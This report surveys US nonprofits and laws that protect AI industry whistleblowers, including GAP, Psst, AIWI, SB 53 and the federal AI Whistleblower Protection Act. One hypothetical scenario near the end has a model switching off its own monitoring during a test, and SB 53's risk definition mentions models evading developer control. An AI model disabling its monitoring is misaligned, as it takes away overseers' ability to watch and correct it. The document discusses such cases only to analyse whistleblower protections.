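# The Government Accountability Project and other organizations that support AI whistleblowers

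## The Government Accountability Project and the legal position of AI workers

The Government Accountability Project (GAP) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that defends whistleblowers (people who report evidence of lawbreaking, mismanagement or serious danger, usually at their own workplace). It has no connection with the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress. GAP takes cases from government agencies and private companies in almost any field, and AI is a small and recent part of its work. Whistleblowers matter in AI because the US government has few other ways to learn what happens inside AI companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls the government's other powers to gather this information "almost nonexistent".

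An AI insider, meaning an employee, contractor or outside tester with non-public knowledge of a company's systems or conduct, can also turn to four other groups. Whistleblower Aid is a nonprofit law firm best known for representing Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents. The National Whistleblower Center is an advocacy group that lists a federal bill on AI whistleblowers among its current campaigns. Psst.org runs an information escrow, which holds a report unread until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a Berlin-based project founded in 2024 as OAISIS. Unlike the other three groups and the Government Accountability Project, it works only on AI.

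GAP is much older than AIWI. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, launched it in 1977. GAP's *Promoting and Sustaining the National Climate Assessment* traces the idea to the think tank's work with Daniel Ellsberg before he released the Pentagon Papers, and to President Nixon's illegal efforts to punish him. GAP says on its home page, *We are the international leader in whistleblower advocacy*, that it has helped more than 8,000 whistleblowers since 1977. That count probably includes a lot of informal advice. The Tech Worker Handbook credits GAP's legal director, Tom Devine, with having "formally or informally" assisted over 7,000 people himself.

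GAP describes its work as litigating whistleblowers' cases, publicizing what they disclose and developing legal reforms. It prefers cases that combine this work, so that helping one client also changes a policy or sets a precedent for the next. Devine, who joined in 1979, won the first Supreme Court test of the federal Whistleblower Protection Act in 2015, according to GAP's *What is a Whistleblower?*, and has helped lead campaigns to pass or defend 36 whistleblower laws.

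Louis Clark, whom GAP credits as its founder, is executive director and chief executive, and Karen Gray is general counsel. AIWI's directory entry *Government Accountability Project* lists more than 30 staff. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Government Accountability Project Inc* show revenue of $4.43 million and expenses of $3.46 million in 2024, after deficits in each of the three years before. Most of the improvement came from program services, meaning income that a charity earns rather than receives as gifts, which rose from about $83,000 to $1.25 million. GAP had a similar windfall in 2012 and ran a deficit of nearly $1.4 million the next year, so one good year is weak evidence that it can afford a new line of work. GAP already gets hundreds of requests for help a year, and it tells applicants that it turns away some that fit its mission because it lacks the capacity.

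### Why AI workers are hard to defend

Dana Gold, GAP's director of advocacy and strategy, said in 2024 that workers at privately held companies like OpenAI are "very vulnerable legally", because no single law protects private employees who report serious abuses. (AIWI's directory reprints the remarks without naming their original outlet.) Congress has instead protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, and it has passed no such statute for AI. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists protections for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, among others. Gold cited the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies to report certain cyberattacks but does not protect an employee who reveals that a company failed to report one.

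Where a whistleblower law does apply, it often covers only reports that someone has broken a law, but many of the things that worry AI staff are legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can, with a little coaxing, give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. An employee who takes those results to the government would be reporting a grave danger but perhaps no violation of the law, in which case many statutes would let the company fire that employee. Judge-made law may help, since courts in many states forbid firings that violate a clearly established "public policy". But that test is so loose that a worker deciding whether to report can hardly know how a court will apply it.

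Workers also risk being sued under the broad non-disclosure agreements that technology companies routinely have them sign. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but the threat of a lawsuit is often enough to keep someone quiet. Trade secret law has a similar effect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects workers who disclose a trade secret only if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The employee with the bioweapon results may therefore lack this protection as well.

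AI companies do have secrets to protect. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one person with access to them. Public warnings about a dangerous capability could also help others to copy it. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That is a decent argument against protecting leaks to the public, but a much weaker one against protecting a confidential report to a government office, which the 2016 act already allows when the subject is a suspected crime.

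OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-known example of how a contract can discourage workers from criticizing their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024, worried that it was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful models. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, and so risked losing equity he had already earned. Press reports estimated its value at $1.7 to $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

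AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts what followed. Kokotajlo confirmed his refusal on May 11 in a comment on the web forum LessWrong. Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Departing staff who wanted to keep their equity had to promise never to criticize OpenAI and never to mention that the agreement existed. The second promise helps explain why the practice, which apparently began in 2017, stayed hidden for so long. The day after the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees the same in a memo, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and promised to release most of those who had signed. By one estimate, more than 500 people had signed. Five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

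On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks. An Associated Press report in The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), described the aim as letting researchers speak up, inside the company and in public, without fear of retaliation.

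All four requests went to the companies, and a company that agrees to one can later withdraw its agreement. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, replied that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

The subject came up again in the fall of 2026, after OpenAI fired safety researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers. AIWI's Karl Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies oversee themselves.

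### What the law protects now

California law matters most because most companies that build frontier models (the most capable ones) have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, whether to a government agency or inside the company. It also bars company policies meant to stop such reports. LawAI considers it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, but it does not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

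SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly fills that gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to Ben Gantt, writing for a labor law project at Harvard, the act protects employees who report, with reasonable cause, a violation of the act itself or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also occur in one of a few listed ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, or through a model evading its developer's control. Gantt's example of a harm outside this definition is a chatbot that fosters emotional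 dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. An employee who reported such a chatbot would probably not meet the threshold, however many users it had harmed.

The act also covers few people. It protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most of a company's own engineers. According to LawAI, an earlier version of the bill included contractors but set the threshold at 100 casualties rather than 50. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrowing to late amendments. Only companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power count as frontier developers. In late January 2026 the only two publicly known were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though the number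 has probably grown since.

SB 53 is a real advance for the workers it covers. It overrides contracts as well as company rules, so a covered employer could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to block a protected report. It also requires the largest developers to set up anonymous internal channels. It is less clear whether the act would compensate a worker who lost a job. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg object that the act, unlike other California whistleblower laws, does not expressly let workers recover compensation for lost income or emotional distress.

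SB 53 may protect most staff more indirectly than through its own whistleblower clause, which does not cover, for example, an engineer with no role in risk assessment. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and a developer that fails to do so violates state law. Section 1102.5 should therefore protect an engineer who reports such a violation, whether or not the engineer works on risk assessment.

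Federal securities law can also protect AI workers when the danger they report affects investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, including workers at Google or Meta who report that investors were misled. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added protections and a reward program, under which the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers. SEC rules also forbid non-disclosure agreements that make no exception for reports to the agency. These rules extend to privately held companies such as OpenAI, whose whistleblowers used them to file a complaint about its agreements in July 2024. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted.

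Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to meet a casualty threshold or involve a violation of the law. New York's attorney general has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Federal employees have had a standard similar to Illinois's for decades. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that GAP has endorsed, would extend that standard to AI workers across the country.

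### GAP's record on technology and AI

In its directory, AIWI tells AI insiders that GAP "does not have a strong background in tech or AI whistleblowing". It also notes that GAP has studied the legal protections available at frontier AI companies and that many of its past investigations involved technology. The case of Charles Borges is a fair test of AIWI's judgment.

Charles Borges was chief data officer of the Social Security Administration. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), an 18-page letter dated August 26, 2025, notified four congressional committees and the US Office of Special Counsel that GAP represented him. According to the letter, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had made a live copy of the agency's master file of Social Security applicants in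 a cloud environment that apparently lacked any security oversight. The data covered more than 300 million people. According to Michigan Public (2025), career security officials had called the plan "very high risk" and had discussed the possibility of reissuing Social Security numbers to millions of Americans. SiliconANGLE's *Whistleblower says DOGE copied Social Security data to insecure cloud environment* (2025) reported the agency's reply that it stores all personal data securely.

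The case shows that GAP can handle a technical disclosure about access controls and cloud systems and bring it to Congress and the national press. But the case has little to do with AI. In the letter's account of the risks, AI comes up only in a suggestion, taken from a think tank article, that DOGE might want the data to train models. Borges also had legal advantages that an OpenAI engineer lacks. He was a federal employee, and GAP filed his disclosure under civil service statutes, citing among other things a "substantial and specific" threat to public health and safety.

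GAP's corporate work may be closer to what an AI insider needs. It filed a whistleblower complaint for Eric Ben-Artzi, who accused Deutsche Bank of misvaluing its credit derivatives. The SEC later awarded him $8 million, which he declined. The OpenAI whistleblowers also tried to use securities law. However, AIWI lists GAP's lawyers as admitted to practice in Maryland, Florida and the District of Columbia, so an AI worker suing for retaliation in a California court would probably need a local lawyer as well.

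No employee of an AI company is publicly known to be a GAP client. The OpenAI insiders whose lawyers are known were represented by others. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the Right to Warn group without charge, and told Gazetteer SF in 2024 that he had 15 former OpenAI employees as clients. The law firm KKC says in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that it represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers.

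GAP could still have AI clients who are not publicly known. It promises not to share a whistleblower's name with anyone without consent, and it has defeated two subpoenas in federal court that would have forced it to reveal names. According to World Justice Project's *Democracy Protection Initiative*, two of GAP's confidential clients were witnesses in the first impeachment investigation of President Trump.

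## What each organization offers an AI insider

GAP, Whistleblower Aid and Psst.org (Psst) employ lawyers who advise whistleblowers directly. The National Whistleblower Center refers people to private lawyers, and AIWI puts insiders' questions to independent experts before the insiders decide whether to report anything.

| Organization | Who can use it | Cost | Anonymous first contact | Lawyers | When to make contact | Main limits |
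|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Whistleblowers in any field, and journalists, nonprofits or lawyers working with them | About $85–$175 an hour; free for clients with no job or resources | No | In-house, plus referrals and co-counsel | Before or after reporting | Up to a month to review an application; little AI experience |
| Whistleblower Aid | Government and private-sector workers | Free, apart from a share of any reward | Yes, but no legal advice without a name | In-house, plus co-counsel | As early as possible | Asks for a claim of waste, fraud, abuse or illegality |
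| National Whistleblower Center | Government and private-sector whistleblowers | Free referral | Unclear; the form is confidential | Referral only | When looking for a lawyer | No legal advice |
| Psst | Tech and government insiders | Free | Yes | In-house, plus referrals | As early as possible | No classified material or bulk documents |
| AIWI | People working on frontier AI | Free | Yes | Referral only | Before disclosing anything | Takes no confidential information |

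AIWI also publishes a directory with entries on GAP, Whistleblower Aid and Psst. AIWI offers its own service, so its descriptions of the others need checking. It lists GAP as having reduced or free fees, in-house lawyers and no anonymous intake, which matches GAP's own pages. GAP asks for a name and address in its *Online Intake Application* and may not review incomplete forms. The first consultation is free, and GAP waives its hourly fee for unemployed clients without resources, until they find a job. If a retaliation case goes to court, GAP asks clients to contribute to the costs according to their means.

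GAP does not accept anonymous applications, but it treats applicants' messages as privileged, so an insider has to trust GAP with a name but need not reveal it to anyone else. The wait could be a bigger problem. GAP may take a month to review an application and does not warn applicants about legal deadlines, some of which are as short as 30 days. An insider who has just been fired could miss one while waiting for an answer.

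AIWI's entry for GAP lists cases with "no legal dimension" as out of scope, which could discourage someone whose lab has broken no law from contacting GAP. GAP might still help, because its form lists a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as a category separate from violations of law.

Whistleblower Aid's scope is less clear. AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* lists cases with no clear lawbreaking as within scope but cases with no suspected lawbreaking as outside it. Psst is the most open of the three to cases where no law was broken. AIWI's *Psst* describes the organization as experienced with disclosures about conduct that is legal but risky or unethical, and adds that almost everything in AI falls into this category.

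### Third Opinion

AIWI was called OAISIS until 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, and co-founder, Maximilian Nebl, are former tech entrepreneurs. Its host organization is Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a German nonprofit that AIWI calls one of the oldest whistleblower support groups in the world.

OAISIS's main service for insiders is Third Opinion, which it started in December 2024. Its *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) says the service is needed because secrecy and non-disclosure agreements make it risky for AI staff to ask an outside expert whether something they have seen is cause for concern.

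According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, an insider first writes a question that contains nothing confidential and does not identify the employer. The insider submits it through Tor, a network that conceals where a user is connecting from. AIWI stores no email addresses, so the insider must log in every day or two to check for a reply. AIWI then arranges an anonymous call, with the camera off, to refine the question and discuss which experts to approach. The insider can suggest experts and can require that only named experts see the question. The experts must agree to keep the question confidential before they receive it. Their answers may take several weeks, and AIWI passes them on with any follow-up questions. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

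AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at a fictional lab that does not publish its evals (tests of what a model can do). Tom first asks whether the lab should publish them. After the call, the question becomes what a lab should consider when deciding whether to publish, when it should not publish, and what other leading labs have done. Tom can then apply the answers to facts that the experts never see.

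That protects Tom, but it prevents the experts from judging a particular test result. They can only describe what kind of result would be alarming. AIWI wants questions to be as specific as possible, yet vague enough that a knowledgeable colleague could not tell where they came from. If only a few people know about a problem, it may be impossible to write a question that meets both requirements. AIWI suggests using a language model on the insider's own computer to disguise writing style, but this doesn't disguise the subject.

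AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Legal privilege does not cover Third Opinion, and a court could order AIWI to hand over messages it has not yet deleted. If an insider is still worried after reading the answers, AIWI offers to find an organization whose lawyers can hear the confidential details. AIWI will also introduce the experts to those lawyers where the law allows, according to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*.

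### Psst's Safe

Psst, founded in September 2024, opened its online deposit box, the Safe, on January 20, 2025. Co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that the aim was to overcome a "first mover problem". Several people at a company may share a concern without finding out, because nobody wants to speak up first.

Before accepting a deposit, Psst tells users to leave the site if their device has any work software on it, since their employer may be able to track what they do. Users describe their concern and select their industry, employer and subject from menus. They can then send the deposit to Psst's lawyers at once, keep it encrypted unless it matches another deposit, or store it privately as a dated record. If two deposits match and both depositors consent, Psst can put the two people in touch to discuss what to do, which may include a lawsuit.

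At launch, insiders who used this information escrow had to place a lot of trust in Psst. Its lawyers looked for matches themselves, and a lawyer had access to the decryption key, which an opponent could try to obtain in court. Gibson hoped to automate the matching "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match".

The extent of legal privilege is also unclear. Psst's home page describes the whole Safe as "protected under legal privilege". But the deposit form bases privilege on the user's intention to seek legal advice, which users confirm only if they agree to be contacted, either immediately or after a match. A private record that someone only stores may not have the same protection.

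Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, or ASML, has designed tools that could reduce the need for trust. One matching system splits each encrypted report into fragments and stores them on independent servers, which release them only when enough reports with the same company and issue have arrived. ASML also devised three ways for users to prove where they work without giving a name:

- A server checks that the user is connecting from the company's network, while concealing from the company that the user is in contact with Psst.
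- A browser extension certifies that the user's LinkedIn account lists a verified work email address, without collecting the user's name.
- The user sends an innocuous message, such as a grocery list with a hidden code, from a work address. The email's cryptographic signature shows that the address is genuine.

The network check and the grocery list seem to conflict with the advice in AIWI's *Psst.org* never to contact Psst through a work network or work email. ASML describes several of its tools as prototypes, and Psst's *About US* advertises for an engineer to use them to build the next version of the Safe, so the current version may not include them.

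Neither Psst nor AIWI appears to have published figures on how many people use the Safe or Third Opinion. This is a serious omission for the Safe, because someone deciding whether to wait for a match needs to know roughly how likely one is.

Psst's best-known AI case involves former Microsoft employees, including Holly Alpine. They disclosed that the company was selling AI to oil companies to help them extract more fossil fuel while promoting AI as a way to cut carbon emissions. Gibson said that coming forward as a group made it harder for Microsoft to identify who supplied the information. The case supports the idea of collective whistleblowing, but it is not evidence that the Safe's matching works, because the employees made their disclosure before the Safe opened. Gibson also represents Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp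 Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*.

### Whistleblower Aid's technology clients

AIWI estimates that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases involve technology. Frances Haugen was one of its first corporate clients. Its founder, John Tye, told the journalist Julia Angwin that Haugen called the group over the encrypted app Signal at the suggestion of a mutual colleague. AIWI credits the group with helping to arrange congressional hearings and coordinating coverage with The Wall Street Journal and 60 Minutes. Whistleblower Aid also represented Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief. With a private law firm as co-counsel, it took his allegations about the company's poor security to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress.

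Whistleblower Aid's Meta case is the most instructive for someone at an AI lab. In May 2025, six current and former Meta researchers told Congress that the company had suppressed research on dangers to children in virtual reality. Whistleblower Aid described the researchers as its clients in a press release on September 8. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in the Senate the next day. The other four were anonymous at the time. Two of them, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, still worked at Meta, which dismissed them in 2026.

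Their lawyers allege that the dismissals were retaliation and that the reorganization Meta cited was an excuse. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, attached the letter making these allegations to a list of questions for Meta. In it, the lawyers also say Meta could identify the two from details in their published declarations, from logs of who had opened which files, and from watermarks that mark each employee's copy of a document. If they are right, withholding a name does little to protect an employee who hands over documents that few people have seen, which would often include a lab's unpublished test results.

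Two firms can also divide the work. According to the letter, Whistleblower Aid represents DeFriez and Sevedge in their dealings with Congress and other investigators, while Katz Banks Kumin, a private firm, represents them over their dismissals.

Insiders can reach Whistleblower Aid anonymously through SecureDrop, an encrypted message system. According to Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop*, even these first messages are privileged, but its lawyers cannot give legal advice until they verify who the person is. The organization usually tells people within two weeks if it is turning them down. It charges nothing unless it recovers a monetary award.

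### The National Whistleblower Center and the OpenAI complaint

The National Whistleblower Center spends much of its effort on advocacy, including its campaign on AI and a push for the SEC to end long delays in its reward program. Its *Find A Whistleblower Attorney* describes a free service for individuals. A separately managed partner, the National Whistleblower Legal Defense and Education Fund, reviews their cases and tries to match them with private lawyers. It has done so for hundreds of people, but it advises applicants to keep looking for a lawyer themselves in the meantime.

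The Center has close ties to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC). Stephen Kohn, a founding partner, helped found the Center in 1988 and is the unpaid chairman of its board, according to National Whistleblower Center's *Stephen M. Kohn*. The Environmental Law Institute lists another partner, Michael Kohn, as the Center's president. To prevent self-dealing, the referral program may not send clients to any lawyer who is a director, trustee, employee, agent or contractor of the Center or the Fund. This rule excludes Stephen Kohn but does not clearly exclude other lawyers at the firm. Someone referred to KKC may want to ask how the firm was chosen.

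KKC's anonymous OpenAI clients were behind the July 2024 complaint to the SEC. The firm doesn't disclose how many there are, referring only to "the anonymous whistleblower(s)". According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the complaint alleged four violations in OpenAI's employment agreements: the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and workers had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep unlawful agreements secret, and give up any whistleblower reward. Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one.

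Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports Kohn's general advice that the safest way to raise a concern about AI safety is an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. This advice is sound when a danger also involves misleading investors or an unlawful contract, but less useful when a lab has done something reckless that neither agency regulates.

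### A withheld test result

Suppose an engineer at a California lab learns that a new model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and that the company left this out of its published safety report. The engineer suspects a cover-up but does not know whether such omissions are normal.

Third Opinion fits this early stage. The engineer could ask when a developer should disclose that a model has interfered with its monitoring, without mentioning the test. But if the company plans to release the model next week, several weeks is too long to wait for an answer. An engineer who is already fairly sure should probably start with a lawyer. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* recommends getting legal advice before taking any other action, and notes that a lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege.

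Psst looks like the best first call. It is free, allows anonymous consultations, and takes concerns about lawful conduct, and Gibson is licensed in California. An engineer who is not ready to act could leave a dated record in the Safe, though waiting for a match makes little sense if the danger is urgent. Whistleblower Aid is a good alternative for someone willing to give their name, especially if they want to reach Congress. If the omission misled investors, the engineer might instead ask the National Whistleblower Center for help finding a lawyer who specializes in SEC complaints.

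GAP accepts applications from people who have not yet reported anything, but it is an unlikely first choice for this engineer because it reviews cases more slowly, charges fees and requires applicants to give their names. It would more naturally get involved once the engineer had decided to go to Congress or the press, as it did for Charles Borges, or after the company had retaliated. A dismissed engineer without savings would pay no hourly fee. For a lawsuit in California, GAP could bring in a local firm as co-counsel, as it often does in complicated cases, according to GAP's *Referral Network & Co-Counsel Partnerships*.

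The services overlap most in the middle of this story, when GAP, Whistleblower Aid and Psst can all give confidential advice, prepare a disclosure and deal with journalists. The groups offer less help at the start and end. At the start, none of the five advertises in-house AI experts who could examine the test result under privilege. At the end, AIWI estimates that a retaliation case commonly costs $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees. AIWI lists three defense funds for AI insiders, but only Psst's belongs to one of the five groups. The others are The Signals Network and LASST, which pays legal expenses in AI safety cases.

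This sequence is an inference from what the groups offer, and there is much less evidence of how they work together in practice. AIWI says it refers insiders to privileged organizations, and that Whistleblower Aid and Psst are ready to use Third Opinion's experts in AI cases. It mentions no such arrangement in its entry on GAP. Psst named GAP among its "established partners" in a funding appeal but did not say what they do together. GAP also co-founded the Whistleblower International Network, to which AIWI's host belongs. There is no public account of an AI insider moving from one of the five groups to another, though the groups' duty of confidentiality could explain that.

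## The joint campaign for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Four of the five groups have backed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the clearest public record of them working together. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House. Two other Republican senators and three Democrats cosponsored Grassley's version.

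The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists six initial endorsers of the bill: GAP, the National Whistleblower Center, The Anti-Fraud Coalition and three AI policy groups. It quotes a leader of each one except GAP. In the rest of the campaign, too, GAP has given its endorsement while the National Whistleblower Center has done more of the visible work.

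On June 10, 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee on health, education, labor and pensions has jurisdiction over the bill. According to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, GAP, the Center, Psst and The Signals Network signed, along with labor, consumer and youth organizations. Whistleblower Aid and AIWI are not on the list. The signatories argued that insiders had usually warned about dangerous technology before regulators did, "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal". They cited the Right to Warn letter as evidence that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation keep AI workers quiet. They did not request any changes to the bill.

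A second joint letter, on December 2, 2025, opposed an effort by some members of Congress to use the annual defense authorization bill to preempt (override) state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *Whistleblower Community Calls on Congress to Reject AI Law Preemption*, credits the Center with leading the response. GAP, Psst and The Signals Network signed again, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Lawrence Lessig. The letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but rejects any deal that accepts preemption in exchange for it.

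The signatories mainly argued that if Congress eliminated the states' AI laws, state protections for people who report violations would formally remain, but workers would have far fewer violations to report. This argument is good for state protections but weaker for the federal bill, which the signatories said would fall short of its potential without meaningful AI laws. As drafted, the bill protects reports about violations of federal law and about certain dangers, so repealing a state law would not narrow its protections. Repeal could still mean that no regulator is able to act on a worker's report.

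### What the bill would do

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would apply beyond AI companies, covering a nurse who reports a hospital's dangerous diagnostic software as well as an engineer at OpenAI. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes two kinds of protected report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

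Workers would have to prove only that their belief was reasonable, not that it was correct. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The House text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation.

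To win a retaliation case, a worker would have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though not necessarily the main reason. The bill takes this test from the whistleblower law for airline workers. Under that law, an employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and alleged that the executive had discriminated against a male employee, which the executive denies. If the bill had been law and had covered the objections, the executive would have needed to show only that the objections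 played some part in the firing. OpenAI would then have had to produce strong evidence for its explanation.

A worker would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. The bill allows up to six years after the retaliation to go to court, or three years after the worker learned the important facts, with an overall limit of ten years. The Center praises these limits for giving workers time to find a new job before suing, but they apply only to the court case. The airline law gives workers 90 days to file with the Labor Department, and the bill adopts that law's procedures without clearly replacing the deadline. A worker who relied on the Center's description and waited a year could lose the right to sue.

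A worker who wins would get the job back, with seniority intact, and twice the lost pay with interest. The employer would also pay compensatory damages, including legal costs. The bill does not provide for punitive damages, but the Center argues that doubling the back pay serves much the same purpose without the heavy burden of proof that workers usually have to meet for punitive damages.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before the worker sought relief. A company that punished someone for a protected report therefore could not use a non-disclosure agreement as a defense. Trade secret law is a harder problem. The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information but contains no separate immunity for disclosing trade secrets. The existing federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law, so a company could argue that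 an employee who gave Congress secret test results about a legal but dangerous model had not acted lawfully. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but adding a sentence to the bill could settle the matter.

### What AIWI and CARMA would change

AIWI supports the bill and directs readers who want to help to the Center's campaign page. In July 2026 it published a detailed critique with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill meets most of the standards for a strong whistleblower law but would leave out some of the people best placed to notice a danger.

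Their first proposal is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that the bill protects any report of a substantial and specific danger. The standard for federal employees contains no such condition. Gitau and colleagues say the extra words are unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and would take years of litigation to interpret.

Suppose an employee discovers that a company's chatbot is contributing to psychotic episodes. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt thinks this would certainly count as a substantial and specific danger to public health. But if the company has added a message reminding users to take breaks, and it fires the employee for going to a regulator, it can argue that the message was an appropriate response and that there was no failure for the employee to report.

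The bill requires only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, so Gitau and colleagues overstate the problem when they say the employee would have to establish this. Timing is a bigger difficulty. An employee who contacts a regulator on the day of the discovery may have no "failure" to report yet, because the company has not had a chance to act.

The argument for keeping the condition is that AI companies deliberately look for dangerous capabilities, and a company that finds one, delays the release and adds safeguards has behaved well. Without the condition, an employee of that company could send the test results to any member of Congress and claim protection, even if the results contained trade secrets and the danger was under control. But employees often can't see what executives are doing about a danger, and a regulator that receives the report can find out. It therefore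 seems better to protect the employee and let the regulator judge the response.

The second proposal is to cover violations of state laws on AI. California, New York and Colorado have moved faster than Congress, but the federal bill would not protect an employee who reports a breach of one of their laws unless the report also concerned a federal violation, a security lapse or a serious danger. The change could matter most to employees of California developers who work in other states, where California's employment protections may not apply. Gitau and colleagues concede that it would add legal complications. Federal judges would have to interpret new state AI laws in retaliation cases, and the bill's reach would change whenever a state changed its AI laws.

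#### Outside testers

AI companies often let outside organizations test a model before release, sometimes without paying them. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so unpaid testers would have no claim against the company whose model they tested.

If a researcher at a nonprofit told a regulator that a lab had left an alarming result out of its safety report, and the lab then cut off the researcher's access, the researcher could not sue the lab under the bill. If the lab instead pressed the nonprofit into dismissing the researcher, the researcher would probably have a claim against the nonprofit rather than the lab, even though the nonprofit might have acted only because it feared losing its own access.

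Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone whom a company gives access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After it passed, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. Congress amended the act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also protected contractors' employees. Getting the definition right at the start would be easier than correcting it later.

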